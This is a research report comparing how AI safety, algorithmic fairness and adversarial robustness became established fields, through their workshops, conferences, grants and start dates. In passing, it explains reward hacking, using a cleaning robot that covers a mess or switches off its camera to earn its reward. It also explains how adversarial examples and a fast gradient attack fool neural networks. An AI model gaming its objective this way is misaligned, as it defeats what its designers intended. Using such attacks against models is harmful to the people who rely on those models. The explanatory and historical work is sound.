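# How AI safety compares with fairness and robustness research in becoming an established field

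## The three fields and the yardstick

AI safety, algorithmic fairness and adversarial robustness are fields of research on how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm. All three developed around machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following rules a programmer wrote. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems, especially highly capable ones, from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Algorithmic fairness is research on detecting and reducing unjust differences in how automated systems treat people and groups. It is part of AI ethics, which also includes privacy and accountability. Adversarial robustness is research on keeping a model's outputs correct when someone alters its inputs to make it fail.

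As research areas become established, they tend to acquire workshops, a conference, grants, university posts, courses, and sometimes a government office. Comparing when AI safety, fairness, and robustness acquired these gives some idea of whether AI safety is becoming established quickly or slowly, and so of how soon its results can change what AI developers do and what governments require. But the comparison means little without defining what belongs to each field and when each began, and both are disputed for AI safety.

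### A problem from each field

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain its subject. The robot learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Trying different ways of mopping is useful, but the robot might also try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system learn by experiment while keeping it from actions that nobody can undo. Engineers can run the risky part in simulation or confine the system to situations from which it can always recover. They can also ask a person to approve each doubtful action, but this fails when the actions come too often or too fast for anyone to judge.

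Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. If designers reward an office-cleaning robot whenever it sees no mess, it can earn the full reward by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something opaque. The robot maximises exactly the formula it received, so this is not a bug in the ordinary sense; the formula was a poor stand-in for a clean office. Researchers call this reward hacking. One family of remedies, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calls reward learning, has the system learn what its objective should be instead of taking a fixed formula from the designers.

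For fairness, a good example is the credit-card problem in Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), *Fairness Through Awareness*. A newspaper had reported that a card company used a tracking network to estimate the income and shopping habits of visitors to its website, and chose on that basis which cards to show them. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit. An obvious remedy is statistical parity, which requires the people who see the good offer to have the same demographic make-up as the population. Dwork and colleagues gave examples in which parity holds and individuals still get blatantly unfair treatment. They proposed a different rule. Let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 for how much two people differ in what matters to the decision, and let M(x) be the probabilities with which the system assigns person x to each outcome. The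 system is fair if, for every pair,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. With only two possible offers and a pair of applicants 0.05 apart, their chances of seeing the better card may differ by five percentage points at most. Within that limit the company may minimise its own losses, and a standard optimisation method, linear programming, finds the best permitted policy. The mathematics is the easy part. Somebody has to supply d, and Dwork and colleagues, who suggested a regulator or a civil rights organisation, conceded that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging aspects of their scheme.

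The standard problem in adversarial robustness comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give a particular wrong answer. The changes were too small to see. In one set of varied pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from different examples, so the fault was not limited to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

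### What settling consists of

Institutionalization is the process by which a research topic gains lasting venues, funding, posts, teaching and official recognition. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins described it as a series of stages in the early 1970s, when he wrote about the researchers on bacterial viruses who helped to found molecular biology. Scattered people first work on a common problem, then form a network in which they read one another's work and visit one another. Teachers and students later gather in clusters at a few institutions, and the topic finally becomes a specialty with its own posts and publications. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross put more weight on conflict in their 2005 general theory of scientific and intellectual movements. In their account, established colleagues resist a new programme, and its success depends on prestigious supporters, money and jobs, places to recruit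 newcomers, and arguments presented in a way that other researchers find persuasive.

Mullins gives a reason to expect the milestones to come in a rough order. Frickel and Gross allow more exceptions, since a rich donor or a public scare could bring money, or even a government office, before the usual scholarly institutions exist.

Researchers already use the same kind of evidence when they argue about the age of their own field. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) argued that the study of attacks on machine learning was well established before 2014. They cited a 2007 workshop, a special issue of a journal, an annual workshop then in its tenth edition, and a book.

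A milestone, then, is a datable step in the process. Eight of them make up the yardstick.

| Milestone | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Workshop series | Enough people share the topic to fill a room more than once. Organisers need little money and can stop at any time. |
| Own conference | Researchers can build a publication record inside the field, before reviewers who know it. |
| Public grants | Officials and reviewers outside the field accept the topic as a proper use of public money. |
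| University centres | A university lends the topic its name, staff and space, usually for longer than one grant lasts. |
| Courses | Students can enter the field without first finding a sympathetic supervisor. |
| Textbooks | Teachers agree on the core of the subject well enough to write it down. |
| Government bodies | A state pays people to work on the topic, and findings have a route to officials. |
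| Share of papers | The topic holds some measurable part of the attention of AI research at large. |

These do not carry equal weight. Two enthusiasts can start a workshop, while a conference needs hundreds of submissions a year and people willing to review them. A minister can create a government body in weeks, so its date may reflect public alarm more than scholarly maturity. A main-track paper, which has passed peer review for a conference's main programme, is stronger evidence of acceptance than a paper at a workshop attached to that conference. The date something first appeared does not show its size or whether it survived.

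The number of years between a field's start and a milestone is the lag, and every lag depends on the start year.

### How fairness and robustness began

Fairness research seems to date from about 2008. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) lists a paper from that year by Dino Pedreshi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini as apparently one of the first on discrimination-aware data mining, the search for discriminatory patterns in records of past decisions. Lenders and Oloo reviewed 1,570 papers from computer science and law for *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). They put the field's age at about fifteen years, which gives nearly the same date, and described its beginnings as slow. Dwork and colleagues added a formal definition of fairness in 2011.

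Audits brought public attention to fairness in algorithms. These audits test a working system from outside by comparing its results for different people. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined the ads that appeared beside searches for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites. On the site with more advertising, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record. The audit established this difference but not its cause. The advertiser said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, which left open whether the advertising system was reflecting prejudice in society.

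In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a criminal risk assessment tool that showed bias against African Americans. Lenders and Oloo found a notable rise in papers on fairness in criminal risk assessment in the years that followed. The timing suggests that the investigation contributed to the rise but doesn't prove it, since machine learning was spreading through every sector in the same years. The field was small until then. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) described the state of the art in summer 2016, eight years after the paper by Pedreshi and his co-authors, and called the field "an emerging discipline".

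Robustness research has two beginnings. Many papers count from the discovery of adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues, posted in December 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) followed a year later with an explanation and a fast method of attack. A network adds up a large number of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With enough pixels, the total change is large even though no single pixel changes visibly. An attacker therefore needs only the direction in which each input raises the network's error, which one quick calculation gives.

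Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a network that read handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they added such images to the training data, the error rate fell to 17.9%. A student could now program and measure both attack and defence, which probably helped the field grow as much as the original surprise did.

Biggio and Roli reject the 2013–2014 start date and call it the primary misconception about their subject. They date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of spam would get it past a filter while leaving the message readable. By 2006, Barreno and colleagues had distinguished attacks on the training data from attacks on the finished system. Biggio and Roli make the stronger case about the origin of the ideas. The later date is still useful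 for marking when interest grew, because by their own account the result on deep networks drew considerable attention and a growing body of papers.

### How AI safety began

Warnings about machines beyond human control are much older than any field devoted to them. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* includes articles by the mathematician Norbert Wiener from 1960 and I. J. Good from 1965, but no lasting group of researchers formed around either. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), on 27 July 2000. Its stated mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This somewhat weakens the case for 2000 as a start year, because the founders set out to build such a system and only later turned to reducing the risk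 from systems built by others.

The Future of Humanity Institute followed at Oxford in 2005. It gave the subject a place at a university, though it studied the long-term future in general and AI was one of several topics. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the period to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing people through technology. Most machine learning researchers were not involved.

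That changed in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, brought AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk together at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter the same year called for research on how to reap AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. It had 8,600 signatories by the time Amodei and colleagues cited it in 2016.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published in June 2016 by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It defined an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system whose designer intended something else, and it grouped accidents by what went wrong in the design. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, which leads to reward hacking or to damaging side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase on its way to a mess. The objective may be right but impractical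 to check often, so the system has to rely on infrequent human feedback. Or the objective may be right but the learning goes wrong, either because the system explores unsafely or because its surroundings differ from those it was trained in. The paper proposed experiments for each problem.

Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could work on these problems without invoking superintelligent machines, and that invoking them invited speculation. They credited the two older institutes with studying some of the same problems, but wrote that neither had focused much on applications to modern machine learning. They also had plenty of earlier technical work to draw on, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes their paper as a survey of 170 others. So in 2016 scattered results acquired a common name and a list of problems ready for experiment, and later writers have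 treated it that way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* calls the list a commonly cited taxonomy, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found increasing growth in yearly publications since 2016, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning.

### Start years and borders

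AI safety therefore has several defensible start years, and they lie further apart than those of the other two fields.

| Field | Candidate start years |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 2000 (Singularity Institute); 2005 (Future of Humanity Institute); 2015 (Puerto Rico conference and open letter); 2016 (*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*) |
| Adversarial robustness | 2004 (attacks on spam filters); 2013 (adversarial examples in deep networks) |
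| Algorithmic fairness | 2008 (discrimination-aware data mining); 2011 (*Fairness Through Awareness*) |

Robustness and fairness each begin with a technical paper, whereas the early candidates for AI safety are organisations, so comparing like with like would favour 2016. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) also supports a late date, as it describes AI safety and AI ethics as both taking formal shape from the mid-2010s, when AI systems came into practical use. But people were working on and raising money for what they called safe AI for well over a decade before 2016, and a start year that leaves them out makes the field seem to have become established faster than it did. The choice matters a good deal, because a government body founded in 2023 has a lag of 23 years from the earliest date and seven from the latest.

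Neither the scope of AI safety nor its starting date is settled. Amodei and colleagues list fairness and security against malicious attackers as neighbouring topics, outside their five problems. The robustness they include concerns unfamiliar surroundings, not deliberate attempts to fool the system. On that reading, the three fields are separate. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* defines AI safety even more narrowly, limiting it to long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

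Other definitions of AI safety include adversarial robustness. CSET, which grants that AI safety has no clearly defined boundaries, examined three areas of safety research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It places defence against adversarial examples within robustness, along with work on corrupted training data and unintended failures. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided AI safety into specification (saying what the system should do), robustness (keeping it safe under disturbance) and assurance (being able to understand and control it). *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) adopts their scheme. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that in 2022 Hendrycks and colleagues named resilience to adversaries among the unsolved problems of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh go furthest, presenting AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety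 engineering and including adversarial attacks among its eight types of risk.

Fairness is therefore the cleaner comparison, since it isn't a branch of AI safety under any of these schemes. Comparing AI safety with robustness risks measuring a field against part of itself, and under the wide definitions a single paper on adversarial examples can count towards both totals.

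## Workshops, conferences and conference tracks

Fairness researchers went from their first workshop to their own conference in four years. The workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) first met in 2014 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. The FAT* conference began in 2018, soon came under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and is now called ACM FAccT. AI safety researchers have run workshops at the big conferences since 2016, but they probably have nothing comparable to FAccT.

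### How a workshop becomes a conference

A workshop is easy to start because a larger conference provides most of what it needs. The organisers usually have to apply to the host conference each year. If they are accepted, the host supplies rooms, registration and an audience that is already in town, while the organisers find reviewers, choose short papers and invite speakers. Workshops often publish no formal proceedings, so a researcher can get criticism of an unfinished paper at a workshop and publish the finished one at a conference some months later. For example, SafeAI, a 2025 workshop at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), planned no proceedings so that authors could submit accepted work elsewhere (*Call for Papers*).

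Organisers who want a conference must themselves find a venue, reviewers for hundreds of submissions, a publisher, a committee that outlasts any one year's volunteers, and usually a learned society to cover the loss if too few people register. Authors also take a risk, because a paper published in a conference's proceedings can't then go to NeurIPS. They will send good work to a new conference only if hiring committees respect that conference or if reviewers elsewhere can't judge the work. The second reason probably mattered a lot in fairness research, where lawyers and social scientists write part of the literature. A machine learning reviewer looking for a better algorithm may see little value in an argument about discrimination law.

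Robustness researchers waited much longer for a conference of their own. The annual workshop that Biggio and Roli cited goes back to about 2008, but the nearest thing to a dedicated conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), started in 2023. In the meantime, general conferences took their papers. Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. both presented their work on adversarial examples at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which has no special connection with security. Ordinary machine learning reviewers could assess this work because its evidence was mathematical and experimental. A field can evidently grow large without its own conference if reviewers at the main ones understand its work.

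### AI safety's workshops

Before 2016, people concerned about AI risk met at one-off events, which gave students no regular place to submit papers each year. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society that runs a large yearly conference, held a symposium in 2005 that marked out the neighbouring field of machine ethics, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The Puerto Rico conference followed in 2015.

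The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild came closer. It first met at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York on 23 June 2016, the same month *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. In a call for papers sent out that April, Steinhardt (2016, *CfP*) asked for work on robustness to strange or hostile inputs, adaptation to changed surroundings, and ways for people to monitor large systems. Two of the six organisers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), and the others came from Stanford, Oregon State and Cambridge. The call did not use the phrase "AI safety", and its examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants.

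Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) announced the second edition for 9 December in Barcelona. That edition had 29 papers, all of which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), a co-sponsor, described as papers in AI safety. CSER said it supported such workshops because they embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* records a third edition at ICML in 2017, the last one known.

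Safety engineers started the longest-running series, the workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE). It is part of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety and reliability whose 2026 edition is the 45th. SAFECOMP lists the 2026 workshop as the ninth, which puts the first in 2018. SafeAI, at AAAI's conference, and AISafety, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), both began in 2019. The editors of SafeAI's first proceedings, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (CEUR-WS, 2019), included a researcher from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and another from a French state laboratory.

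The SafeAI workshop grew for a while. Its first edition had 22 papers (CSER, *SafeAI Workshop*, 2019), and its fifth accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters from 48 submissions (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, 2023). The 2023 programme ranged from chest X-rays and driverless regional trains to a panel on alignment and artificial general intelligence.

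The AISafety workshop had a harder time. *The IJCAI-19 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (AI Safety 2019)* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first edition, a two-day event in Macao. In 2023 the organisers shared a programme with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, saying in Safe RL's *AI Safety* that merging the two would make it more compelling. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported that the 2024 edition in South Korea drew only 11 submissions and accepted 8.

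The series received only eleven submissions in 2024, two years after ChatGPT had made AI risk a public subject, but that number is a poor guide to the size of the field. Authors may have had better places to send their work by then, including AAAI's main programme. The series also stayed close to industrial safety engineering (one of its 2024 keynotes dealt with aviation rules), while many newcomers were studying language models.

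The SafeML workshop at ICLR 2019 shows how much counts of AI safety events depend on how the field is defined. Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers, wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that they wanted to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term problems. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were on adversarial examples and 5 on long-term safety or value alignment. The rest dealt with interpretability, other kinds of robustness, safe reinforcement learning, verification, fairness and privacy. The submissions were already skewed, with half of those on near-term problems being about adversarial examples. Counting SafeML as a milestone for AI safety therefore largely means counting robustness research.

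The two groups found some common ground there. Panellists pointed out that a system which games its reward can be seen as finding adversarial examples for its reward function. For example, a cleaning robot that covers a mess instead of removing it has found an input on which the reward function gives the wrong answer. But the panel warned that a solution to a near-term problem may not be general enough to help with alignment.

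NeurIPS hosted an ML Safety Workshop in 2022. Computer vision researchers have their own workshop series, Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains, which reached its seventh edition in 2025 (CVF, *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*, 2025) and ran again in 2026.

| Workshop series | First held | Latest known edition | Size, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (ICML, NIPS) | 2016 | Third, 2017 | 29 papers in December 2016 |
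| WAISE (SAFECOMP) | 2018 | Ninth, 2026 | No separate figure |
| SafeAI (AAAI) | 2019 | Fifth, 2023 | 22 papers in 2019; 28 accepted from 48 in 2023 |
| AISafety (IJCAI) | 2019 | 2024 | 8 accepted from 11 in 2024 |
| SafeML (ICLR) | 2019 | 2019 | 35 papers, about 100 people |
| ML Safety Workshop (NeurIPS) | 2022 | 2022 | No figure |
| SafeAI (UAI) | 2025 | Second, 2026 | No figure |

WAISE's own size is hard to determine because the publisher of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* gives a combined total for six workshops, with 43 papers accepted from 61 submissions.

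Several newer workshops met in 2026. The SafeAI workshop at UAI, which numbers its editions separately from the older AAAI series of the same name, held its second meeting in August in Amsterdam. SafeAI (2026) gave its theme as agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own over long periods. IJCAI hosted a first workshop on Safe Physical AI, for robots and other machines with bodies. The first International Workshop on AI Safety and Security took place in Canterbury in April, and the draft programme in the University of Kent's *AI-SS 2026* had room for four papers. NeurIPS meets in December, so its 2026 workshops have not yet taken place.

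Organisers seem to find it easier to launch a new workshop than to enlarge an old one. According to Interactive AI Magazine, AAAI's 2025 conference alone included a workshop on datasets for AI safety and another on preparing for a world with superintelligence. Having workshops on such different topics makes AI safety easy to enter from almost any part of AI research. It also means no single workshop has become the obvious one to build a conference on, the way FAT/ML did for fairness.

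### Quality, people and private meetings

An edition number shows little more than that somebody organised the event again. Acceptance rates don't measure quality well either. SafeAI accepted 35% of submissions as full papers in 2023 and AISafety accepted 72% in 2024, but a low rate can result from strong competition or from many weak submissions. Both series asked for at least two reviewers per paper, who could see the authors' names, which is lighter scrutiny than the main programme of a large conference usually involves.

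The lists of organisers partly show who stayed in the field. Four of the five editors of SafeAI's first proceedings were still organising AISafety five years later. Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped organise the NIPS workshop in December 2016 as a researcher at Berkeley, spoke at SafeML in 2019, co-wrote a paper for SafeAI in 2023, and by 2025 was a chair of AAAI's alignment track. So the core group of organisers is fairly stable, but the published record doesn't show whether the hundred people who attended SafeML became AI safety researchers or went back to other work, such as image classifiers.

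Some meetings leave little public record. In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists from over six countries to discuss safety testing. The meeting was closed to the public and held under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to the people who made them. The hosts published a summary, but they were not obliged to, and a company that gathers its own safety staff for two days has less reason to publish one. Because companies and nonprofits do much of their AI safety research outside public events, a list of such events probably understates activity in this field more than it does in fairness, though the size of the difference is unknown.

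### Room at the main conferences

AAAI has gone further than the other large conferences by giving AI safety a track, a part of the main programme with its own chairs and reviewing criteria. The track was new for the 2023 conference, according to AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, and it focused on engineering. Its topics included formal verification, anomaly detection, and control under uncertainty, and its chairs wanted work on systems that could analyse and guarantee their own safety. For 2024 AAAI widened the title to Safe, Robust and Responsible AI. In 2025 it added a special track on AI Alignment, whose topics included scalable oversight, governance and superintelligence.

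In the call for its 2025 conference, AAAI said it wanted the track to present safety problems as fundamental research questions on the same level as work on AI capabilities. A track suits this goal better than a separate conference because a paper on oversight in AAAI's main proceedings reaches people who would never travel to a safety conference, and it counts for as much on an author's record as a paper on planning or computer vision.

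The usual worry about general conferences is that reviewers may apply the wrong test, for example by looking for a higher score on a standard benchmark when the paper argues that the benchmark rewards bad behaviour. AAAI (2025) tried to address this in its call for the 2026 conference by setting separate criteria for the alignment track. Reviewers had to ask whether a paper addressed a problem central to safe systems aligned with human values, whether it engaged with earlier work on alignment, and whether its evaluation proved the method useful for that purpose. Papers could not move between this track and the main one, so authors had to choose in advance which criteria their work would be judged by.

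AAAI's special track on AI alignment appears to have grown by at least half between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 volume contains at least 96 papers, averaging just over nine pages each (AAAI, 2026). At that length, the 586-page issue from the 2025 conference would hold about 63 papers (AAAI, 2025). A third track is due in February 2027, with decisions on papers at the end of November 2026 (AAAI, *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*).

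Some of those papers are not about AI safety as most people in the field would understand it. The 2026 volume has work on how confirmation bias affects human overseers, on deceptive language models and on reporting incidents with general-purpose AI. But it also has a test of how well language models write Chinese essays, a method for improving colour perception in vision models and a measure of how realistic a three-dimensional shape looks. "Alignment" has several meanings in machine learning, including matching images to text or a score to human taste, and some authors evidently used a looser one. The figure of 96 is best read as the maximum number of alignment papers among those entries.

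AI safety researchers also publish in ordinary conference programmes, without a dedicated track or conference. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched twelve conferences for papers on safety and ethics between 2020 and 2025, and found almost as many purely on safety as purely on ethics. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing. The three specialised ones were FAccT, SaTML and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), none of which is for AI safety alone.

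Because AI safety research is scattered across venues, nobody can read the year's best work in one volume or meet most of the people who produced it at one event. Governance papers, which rest on legal or political argument, fit machine learning conferences no better than early fairness papers did. AAAI's track accepts them, but AAAI could drop the track, which had three different names in its first three years.

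### Whether AI safety has a flagship

The obvious candidate for a dedicated AI safety conference is that of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new society. Its first meeting was closer to a policy gathering than to an academic conference. It took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, just before a summit of governments on AI, and ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, as Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reported. Attendance was free but by invitation. People applied with a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

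The second IASEAI meeting, at UNESCO in Paris in 2026, looked more like an academic conference. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, though the article is enthusiastic and the figure may well come from the organisers. More important for an academic's career, AAAI Press took on the accepted papers, which gives each one a copyright agreement, a permanent identifier and a place in a recognised series. The online proceedings hold 58 items, apparently all from this second meeting. The number of rejected submissions is unclear, so outsiders cannot yet judge how selective the conference is.

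| | ACM FAccT | IASEAI conference | AAAI alignment track |
|---|---|---|---|
| First held | 2018 (as FAT*) | 2025 | 2025 |
| Peer review | Full papers | Invitation or abstract in 2025; accepted papers in 2026 | Full papers, with criteria for alignment |
| Proceedings | ACM | AAAI Press, for the 2026 papers | AAAI Press |
| Sponsoring society | ACM | IASEAI itself | AAAI |
| Size | Well over 100 papers a year recently | 58 published items and more than 800 people in 2026 | At least 96 papers in 2026 |
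| Independent event | Yes | Yes | No |

IASEAI resembles FAccT in form. It is a standalone conference, has its own society and now publishes its papers. But it is younger and smaller, and its sponsor has no long record of sustaining conferences through bad years. The bigger difference is in subject. IASEAI's founders chose to cover safety and ethics together, so the conference is as much for fairness researchers as for alignment researchers. The papers at the 2026 meeting included one on which household tasks people want robots to take over and another on privacy in language models. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human rights and democratic values.

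It is unclear whether safety and ethics researchers will share IASEAI. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their paper for IASEAI's own community, mapped which authors had published together and found that 83.1% of these collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. A small number of papers accounted for most of the connections between the two sides. The 83.1% figure may overstate the divide, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by counting keywords from two lists, and 51% of the authors in their network had used words from both. Still, ethics researchers have little reason to move to a third conference when they already have FAccT and AIES, both of which are established. The chairs of AIES (2025) reported an "astounding increase in submissions" that year.

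AAAI's track meets the criteria for peer review, proceedings and sponsorship more easily than IASEAI does, and it publishes more papers. But unlike IASEAI, it has no membership, budget or audience separate from AAAI's. The track shows that a large society accepts the topic, which a small independent conference could not do.

AI safety has no flagship venue of its own comparable to FAccT, which fairness research has had since 2018. Whether safety reached this milestone in part in 2025 or 2026 depends on how closely a venue must resemble FAccT. In 2025, AAAI gave safety researchers a place to build a publication record with reviewers who know the subject. They gained an independent conference with published proceedings in 2026, which they share with ethics researchers.

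## Research grants and who pays for them

The US government opened grant programmes for fairness and for adversarial robustness in 2019. It opened one for AI safety in 2023, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. That programme took applications twice and then closed. Britain and Canada have since committed larger sums, and in June 2026 NSF and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced AI Forge, which covers both safety and robustness.

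These dates depend on what counts as a safety programme. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, funded ways to guarantee the behaviour of vehicles and other machines that learn. The 2019 robustness programme also counts if defence against adversarial examples is considered part of AI safety. The 2023 programme was probably the first from a US agency to focus on the safety of machine learning in general.

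### Private money came first

For most of its history, AI safety research depended on donations. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million among 37 research projects, most of it from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy contributed to that round and soon became the field's largest donor. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and in practice recommends grants that Good Ventures pays. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* describes a typical grant from January 2024, which gave Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas $1 million over two years to study how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves.

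In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reorganised its work into funds that other donors can join. Relying on very few donors had already hurt the field. The FTX Future Fund gave out millions for AI safety in 2022 until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November. Some recipients had to return money.

NSF's programme opened three months after the collapse but wasn't a response to it. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a short notice to people in the field, the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation.

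### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF published its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The agency planned to spend $10 million a year for two years on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones for up to $1.5 million over four. Five smaller awards and four larger ones at these maximums would total $10 million.

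The $20 million came jointly from NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. Good Ventures normally funds the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so that $5 million is probably the whole private share, which would leave NSF paying $15 million.

NSF uses "learning-enabled system" to mean any system with a machine learning component, from a medical device to a general-purpose model that other products build on. NSF objected that researchers ordinarily test such systems on a fixed set of examples, which gives little assurance when conditions change. Proving that a system is safe for every possible input may be impossible, so NSF asked for evidence stronger than fixed tests but short of proof, using systematically generated data that represents realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions.

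Each applicant had to do the following:

- name the learning components and justify their use;
- explain in plain English what safety would mean for the whole system, precisely enough to prove or measure it;
- list the assumptions about the surroundings under which the system would be safe;
- supply an automated or partly automated way to establish how safe the system is;
- check that method through simulation, prototypes and work with an actual system.

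For a delivery robot, the claim might be that it stays at least a metre from pedestrians in all but one in a million encounters, provided its cameras are clean and nobody is running. The researchers would then have to develop a way to estimate that rate and show that the estimate is accurate on a real robot. NSF returned proposals for the larger awards without review if they did not include an experiment on a real system.

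NSF also excluded projects that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, which stopped applicants from relabelling ordinary machine learning as safety research. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries too. NSF therefore defined safety research much as Amodei and colleagues had in 2016.

NSF's call covered alignment, though not as its main subject. Among the behaviours that developers should prevent, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes reward hacking well. It also invited methods for reverse-engineering the internal logic of a trained model. But the demand for a precise definition of safety suits some problems better than others. Engineers can specify exactly how close a robot may come to a person, but in alignment, often nobody can write down what the designers want. A formula can also be precise and still wrong, as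 the cleaning robot's was.

### What the programme paid for

NSF awarded slightly more than planned in the first round, giving $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, December 2023) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory had a part in two of the projects, one of each grant size.

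The University of Virginia's project, CRASH, is typical of the list. Its researchers set out to stress-test existing self-driving car software in rare but realistic situations where it might fail, and then improve it so that it doesn't fail the same way again. The "adversarial scenarios" in the project's full title are a testing tool rather than the work of a real adversary, which is presumably why the project qualified. CRASH addresses the problem of unfamiliar surroundings described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It has little to do with alignment, because there is no real dispute about what the car should do.

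Researchers on Harvard's project *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term* want mathematical assurance that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, and they plan to get it by building lasting checks and fail-safes. A fail-safe can stop a model from acting on a bad objective without giving it a better one, so the project might succeed and still leave the harder half of the problem unsolved.

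Only one other project in the first round was clearly about generative models. In it, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms to check and enforce safety limits on AI systems that produce sequences, hoping to reduce discrimination and align systems with human values. Most of the remaining nine projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or safe learning by trial and error.

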